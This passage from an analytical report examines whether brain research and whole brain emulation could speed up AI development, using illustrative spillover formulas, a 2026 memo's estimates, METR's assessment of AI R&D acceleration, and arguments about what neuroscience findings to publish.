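The evidence for the reversed flow is good for tools and thinner for ideas. It doesn't show how much brain research contributes to AI, because neuroscience could take more and more from AI while giving as much as ever, just as a country's exports can grow while its trade deficit widens. Measuring that contribution requires examining the AI systems themselves. Researchers who examined recent brain-inspired designs traced most of the gains to ordinary engineering. That finding, rather than the reversed flow, is the reason to think that brain research probably contributes little to AI at present.

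The weakest step in the argument is the comparison between emulation research and other brain research. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the 2026 memo that doubts the value of emulation, scientists have good equations for how a neuron responds within milliseconds but not for how its connections change over hours and days. An emulation that could learn would need rules for these slower changes, and a project that found them would have something that no earlier brain research could offer AI developers. A project that failed before finding them would mostly produce the same kinds of maps and recordings as ordinary neuroscience. The recent record is therefore a fair guide to the early years of an emulation programme, but not to its later years.

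The comparison also assumes that few people in AI will look for useful findings. The forum essay opposing emulation research gives a counterexample, a company called Flourish. According to the essay, Flourish has $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists wants to collect brain data at several scales to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

Engineers have independently rediscovered principles of the brain often enough to make the fourth step plausible. They arrived at attention, and at networks that leave most of their parts idle, without needing brain data. Gershman's innocent-eye argument is a reason to expect more such rediscoveries. But the known cases include only principles that engineers did reach. Nobody can list the ones they have missed, because neuroscientists have not found them either.

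### A simple model of the risk

A rough formula helps to keep these questions apart:

expected speed-up = N × u × t × q.

N is the number of findings brain researchers make in a given period, u is the share of them that AI developers can use, t is the average time a usable finding saves developers, and q is the chance that they would not have found the same thing anyway. The formula is only an illustration. Nobody has measured its terms, and the examples below use invented numbers.

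The reversed flow bears mainly on u, q and N. If AI developers borrow little from recent neuroscience, u is probably low. If they often reach the same ideas by themselves, q is low too. But neuroscientists' new machine-learning tools raise N, and they may also raise u, because an engineer can run a network trained on brain recordings without first translating a biological description into a program. The direction of the flow has no obvious bearing on t.

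| | N | u | t | q | Expected speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new tools | 100 | 2% | 30 days | 50% | 30 days |
| Output doubles, usable share halves | 200 | 1% | 30 days | 50% | 30 days |
| Engineers also rediscover more | 200 | 1% | 30 days | 25% | 15 days |
| Output rises tenfold instead | 1,000 | 1% | 30 days | 25% | 75 days |

If research output doubles while the share AI can use halves, the risk stays the same even though the typical finding is worth half as much to AI. The value of the typical finding is therefore a misleading measure of the risk on its own. More rediscovery reduces the speed-up, but a large enough rise in output more than makes up for it.

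N's real growth rate is hard to judge, because findings probably grow much more slowly than data. A map of a second fly teaches neuroscientists less than the first one did.

The formula can also mislead because it multiplies averages. Suppose there are two usable findings. There is a 10% chance that engineers would have missed the first, which would save one day, and a 90% chance that they would have missed the second, which would save 100 days. The average saving is 50.5 days and the average chance is 50%, so the formula gives 2 × 50.5 × 50%, or 50.5 days. Working out the expected saving from each finding and adding the two gives 0.1 + 90, or 90.1 days. In practice, the formula probably also underestimates the saving, because the ideas that would save engineers the most time tend to be the ones they would struggle to find by themselves.

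### One finding that outweighs a hundred

Suppose brain researchers make 101 findings. One saves AI developers two years and the other hundred save them no time, so the average saving is about a week per finding. A historian who traced 20 of the findings, picked at random, would miss the important one four times out of five, and would then report that brain research had contributed nothing to AI.

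Even after a hundred worthless findings in a row, the chance that the next one is valuable could still be as high as 3%, since at that rate a run of a hundred failures would occur about one time in twenty. A 3% chance of saving two years is an expected saving of 22 days, which is a large risk when it applies to every new finding.

This arithmetic does not show that a valuable finding exists, since it works just as well for research on ant colonies. The argument is stronger for brains because engineers would still like to copy the brain's data efficiency. There is also a precedent, though an old one. Most of neuroscience's contribution to AI comes from very few ideas, chiefly the artificial neuron and the layered visual system, and an average over all mid-twentieth-century neuroscience would not have indicated their importance.

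### A published estimate

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* includes an appendix that sorts 20 well-known AI ideas by how much they owed to neuroscience. Its writer produced the appendix with the AI model Claude. It lists two ideas as owing a lot (the neural network itself and the convolutional network), five as owing a little and 13 as owing nothing. Some of these classifications are disputable. For example, dropout is among the 13, although Hassabis and colleagues trace it to the randomness of real neurons.

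From this list, and from how much the world spends on AI and on neuroscience, the memo guesses that neuroscience accounts for an average of 3% of AI progress. Its single most likely figure is zero. The average is higher because a few of the possible outcomes are much larger. The memo then compares a $100 million investment in emulation with a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience, and puts it at 7%. Together these give

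0.03 × 0.07 × 365 ≈ 0.8 days.

So $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day, or by about four days on the memo's highest estimate.

The memo also includes an estimate based on rare breakthroughs. If neuroscience has a 20% chance per decade of supplying a missing insight that speeds up AI by five years, the expected gain is one year per decade, or 10%. At 10% instead of 3%, the same investment speeds up AI by about two and a half days.

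Both versions assume that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI no more than the average dollar spent on related neuroscience, which is the point in dispute. They also describe a small investment, while Schons thinks a first human emulation could eventually cost tens of billions of dollars. At the memo's central rate, $10 billion would bring AI forward by about 11 weeks.

The memo calls a day negligible, but its estimate of the benefit from the same $100 million is smaller still. It gives a 1% chance to a world in which emulations are useful and governments have agreed to a moratorium on AI. In that world, the money adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance that emulations arrive before the moratorium collapses, and their arrival lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The total benefit is

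0.01 × 0.003 × 0.10 = 0.000003,

or three in a million.

The memo does not weigh this benefit against the lost day. Suppose each extra year before advanced AI arrives lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point (an invented figure), because people have longer to prepare. Losing 0.8 days then adds about 21 in a million to the risk, seven times the benefit. The two would balance if an extra year lowered the risk by about 0.14 percentage points. Someone who accepts the memo's numbers and thinks an extra year lowers the risk by more than that should regard the investment as harmful, even though the spillover is tiny.

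### Whether faster AI closes the window

A finding can speed up AI only if it arrives while developers still need it. The best public evidence on how long they might need it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

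METR's main measurement was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

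A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the people doing the research, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) AI improves through larger training runs as well as better methods. If only the methods are speeding up, they must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and in a simple model where the two matter equally,

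rate of new methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

Tripling the rate through labour alone would therefore take nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easier discoveries first, so Cotra thinks the present gain may be around tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty.

This lowers t in the illustrative model. If AI researchers now work ten times as fast, a finding that would once have saved them a year of work saves them about five weeks. It would save more time if it let them skip experiments, because those depend on computing power. Five weeks could also matter more than a year once did if AI is changing quickly and people are trying to put safeguards in place.

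Faster AI also changes which findings arrive in time. Let A be the time developers would take to reach an idea, or a better one, on their own, and B the time brain researchers would take to deliver it in usable form. The finding can save at most A − B, and nothing if B is longer than A. B consists of the time to collect the data and the time to interpret them. In a hypothetical case, faster AI halves A and makes interpretation ten times as fast, but does not speed up the handling of brain tissue.

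| | Collecting data | Interpretation | Brain research delivers after | Developers get there alone after | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New brain map, old pace | 6 years | 2 years | 8 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| New brain map, faster AI | 6 years | 0.2 years | 6.2 years | 5 years | None |
| Existing data, old pace | None needed | 12 years | 12 years | 10 years | None |
| Existing data, faster AI | None needed | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 5 years | 3.8 years |

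Faster progress in AI makes spillover less likely from findings that need a new brain map, because the work on the tissue still takes six years and the findings may come too late to matter. But it makes spillover more likely from findings that someone could extract from data already in public archives. People who think the pace of AI has made spillover irrelevant usually have the first kind of finding in mind.

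The result for new maps also depends on how fast AI is advancing. At 1.4 times the old pace, developers would take 7.1 years to get there alone, and a new map would still save them almost a year. The map would stop saving time at about 1.6 times the old pace, which is inside METR's confidence interval. If the acceleration feeds on itself, it could very soon be too late for a new map to help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a simple extrapolation puts AI systems that fully drive their own improvement less than a year away. Almost no brain map started now would be ready by then.

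### Whether AI could extract principles from brain data

Nobody has shown that AI systems can find a useful new algorithm in a wiring map, so the risk from existing data remains hypothetical. The main reason to think they could is that developers can turn the search into a well-specified task, the kind on which METR measured the acceleration. Developers could have an AI propose thousands of learning rules that fit the data, build each one into a small network and keep those that improve its performance, without anyone needing to recognise a rule as meaningful.

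One commenter on the forum essay doubted that detailed brain data would reveal how intelligence works. The commenter argued that engineers can already read every connection and every unit's activity in a language model, yet this hasn't led them to a theory of intelligence. A brain map is much less complete. The comparison is a good one for theories that people can understand, but weaker for the trial-and-error search described above, which needs only a better score.

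A company with an AI that can invent and test learning rules can also use it directly on the company's own models, where results come back quickly and without the complications of biology. Brain data would have to narrow the search enough to justify the extra work, and would be most attractive if direct research on models stalled. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Cotra's point about easy discoveries applies here too. As good ideas become harder to find, an outside source of them becomes more valuable.

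Governments might also keep the window open by imposing a moratorium. Developers would then take much longer to reach an idea by themselves, and many would never reach it, so q would rise towards 1. Independent rediscovery, which makes spillover look fairly harmless today, would therefore offer the least protection during a moratorium, which is when emulation is most worth having, according to the 2026 memo.

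How much this matters depends on the moratorium's terms. A limit on large training runs would not stop a small team from testing an algorithm taken from the brain. The forum essay raises this concern in particular, because conceptual research on small computers is hard to track and could weaken a pause from within.

### Byrnes and the two kinds of brain circuit

Steven Byrnes, whose theory of inborn signals is described earlier in this report, favours connectomics but hopes that researchers will take a long time to reverse-engineer the brain's learning algorithms. Those algorithms run mainly in the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. The inborn signals come from the hypothalamus and brainstem, and include the drives behind compassion and other social feelings. If people worked out the learning algorithms first, they could build powerful brain-like AI without knowing how to make it care about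 anyone. Byrnes therefore wants neuroscientists to understand the drives as long as possible before they understand the learning algorithms.

Most researchers who are good at algorithms study the learning circuits. Byrnes thinks wiring maps would help research on drives catch up, because they reveal much more about drives than about learning. A map of an adult's cortex is like the finished weights of a trained network, which give only indirect evidence of how the network learned. Neuroscientists have also already published an enormous number of papers on the structure of the cortex, so a larger map would add little. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain a few thousand small groups of neurons that do different jobs, and Byrnes estimates that laboratories characterise about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, they would need centuries to finish. A map would help researchers choose which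 groups to study first, though it would not explain what each group does.

Marblestone and Payne make a similar case to funders in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They call the existing maps of a cubic millimetre of cortex "scientifically dazzling but strategically insufficient", because the maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Payne works at E11 Bio, which develops brain-mapping technology, so has a professional interest in the answer.

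In the model's terms, Byrnes expects whole-brain maps to have a low u for AI capabilities. For safety, the equivalent of q would be high, because a developer can build a capable AI without learning how human kindness works, and so is unlikely to discover it by accident. The reversed flow makes little difference to this argument, which depends on what each part of the brain does.

However, Marblestone's own hypothesis is that inborn objectives help animals learn from little experience. If so, a map of the circuits that supply these objectives could make AI more capable as well as kinder. Marblestone thinks the objectives are among the most valuable things AI could borrow, whereas Byrnes believes they are rarely useful for building general AI. The maps are safer to publish if Byrnes is right.

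Timing is another problem. Byrnes hopes for a basic human connectome by about 2040 or 2050. He has predicted that language models will stop improving before they can transform the world, but METR's results are evidence that improvement had not slowed by October 2026. If improvement continues, the connectome will arrive too late to speed up the first very powerful AI, but also too late to make it safer.

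The forum essay's writer agrees that connectomics may be an exception but remains sceptical, because an emulation project would map the cortex along with everything else. The writer also doubts that anyone can solve the safety problem while avoiding the question of how intelligence works, and compares a funder to a buyer at a used-car lot where there is probably a good car, but the buyer cannot tell which one it is. Byrnes replied that funders still have to judge each project on its details, and should give any risk of speeding up AI heavy but not infinite weight. The two agree about emulation projects announced without details. Byrnes's weakly held guess is that such projects will do net harm.

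### Scanning before neuron models

In a forum discussion from around 2020, one commenter suggested that emulation researchers improve brain scanners and not work on neuron models. The commenter reasoned that evolution shaped the brain's wiring to suit biological neurons, so the wiring would not be much use in a network whose units behave quite differently. A good model of a neuron would remove that obstacle.

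Another participant replied that developers could train networks to imitate brain activity directly, without a model of the neurons that produced it, and asked what else anyone would do with decades of expensive data from partly scanned brains. The first commenter conceded that imitation might get around the obstacle. Later brain-tuning experiments tried something like it, with small gains so far. But imitating activity requires recordings from living brains, which a wiring map of dead tissue doesn't provide. The objection therefore applies more strongly to better recording than to better mapping.

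Byrnes gives another reason for scanning first. Once researchers understand the brain well enough to emulate one, they will probably also understand it well enough to build brain-like AI, and somebody will build it before emulation is ready if a brain still has to be scanned. If complete maps of human brains already existed, emulation might come almost as soon as brain-like AI. Scanning early would therefore shorten the time between the first brain-like AI and the first emulations.

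The weakness of this plan is that a team that scans first might have to scan again. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that a finished map is useful for emulation only if it captured the right molecular details, and that researchers cannot know which details matter until they have working models of neurons.

### What the positions imply

The 2026 memo also argues against large investments in emulation because emulations would arrive too late, whatever brain research does for AI. It forecasts general AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, while a human emulation is unlikely before the mid-2040s. Even with very advanced AI, the remaining work would take at least six months and easily more than a year, because neurons take one to three months to mature in a dish and a team would have to test its methods on mice. Funding now would shorten this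 only slightly. Fewer than 500 people work on emulation, so the field could not quickly put a billion dollars to use. The memo estimates that each dollar of a $10 million investment does five times as much good as each dollar of a $100 million one, and 30 times as much as each dollar of a $1 billion one.

Organisers of the Berkeley workshop that Rao describes had similar expectations but drew the opposite conclusion. They treated forecasts that general AI would arrive sooner as a reason to consider speeding up emulation. METR's results make speeding it up more urgent but also less likely to succeed.

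The table shows what each position implies. Not everyone who holds these positions has stated a policy on publication, so the publication column is based on their reasoning.

| Position | Funding | Publication | Effect of the reversed flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Connectomics, especially of the hypothalamus and brainstem | Release maps, hold back work on how the cortex learns | Little, because the argument depends on which circuits people study |
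| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* | Small grants at most | Little reason for secrecy | Supports the low estimate of spillover, but not the claim that emulation comes too late |
| Scanning before neuron models | Scanners and tissue preparation | Release scans, hold back neuron models | Weakens it if AI tools can infer neurons' behaviour from scans |
| The forum essay | Nothing aimed at emulation | Hold back methods as well as results | Little, because the essay already accepts that AI has borrowed little |

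One commenter on the essay argued that this hardly mattered, because AI companies are improving their systems without help from emulation research and will build superintelligence anyway unless governments stop them. The writer replied that the case for emulation assumes a human brain can do something important that AI cannot. An emulation project would have to put that ability into a computer before the project was complete, and AI developers could then use it. If AI already has the ability, emulation has lost its advantage.

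The reply works against people who want emulations for their intelligence, but it is weaker against those who want them for their human motives, which could be valuable even if AI were already smarter. Those people would still need to explain how a slower mind, costing about $40,000 an hour to run by the memo's estimate, could have much influence over a faster and cheaper AI.

### Deciding what to publish

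Neuroscientists usually release their maps and recordings for anyone to use, while AI companies increasingly keep their methods secret. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This secrecy makes it hard for brain researchers to find out whether AI developers already have an idea, which they would want to know when deciding whether a finding is safe to publish.

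It also means that q differs from one developer to another. The leading company may have discovered a method years ago and kept it secret. A neuroscience paper describing the same method would not help that company, but could help its competitors catch up. Whether this is harmful depends on which outcome is the concern. The paper would not change when the first very powerful AI appears, unless the added competition made the leader hurry, but more developers would be able to build one.

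Raw data raise a different problem, because nobody can withdraw them once they are published. A team that releases a brain map today makes it available to every future AI system. In the past, a large archive was fairly safe to publish if people could not make sense of it. If AI systems become much better at interpreting such data, everything already in the archive loses that protection. For raw data, AI's usefulness to neuroscience therefore strengthens the old worry about spillover.

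Secrecy also has drawbacks, because correcting large maps takes many laboratories and researchers who study disease use the same data. A funder could limit these drawbacks by restricting only the findings that seem most useful to AI, such as rules for how synapses change during learning, and by agreeing on the restrictions before the work begins. Each restriction could end once developers have found the restricted idea, or a better one, by themselves. In the invented example above, that would take ten years at the old pace of AI progress and five at the new one.
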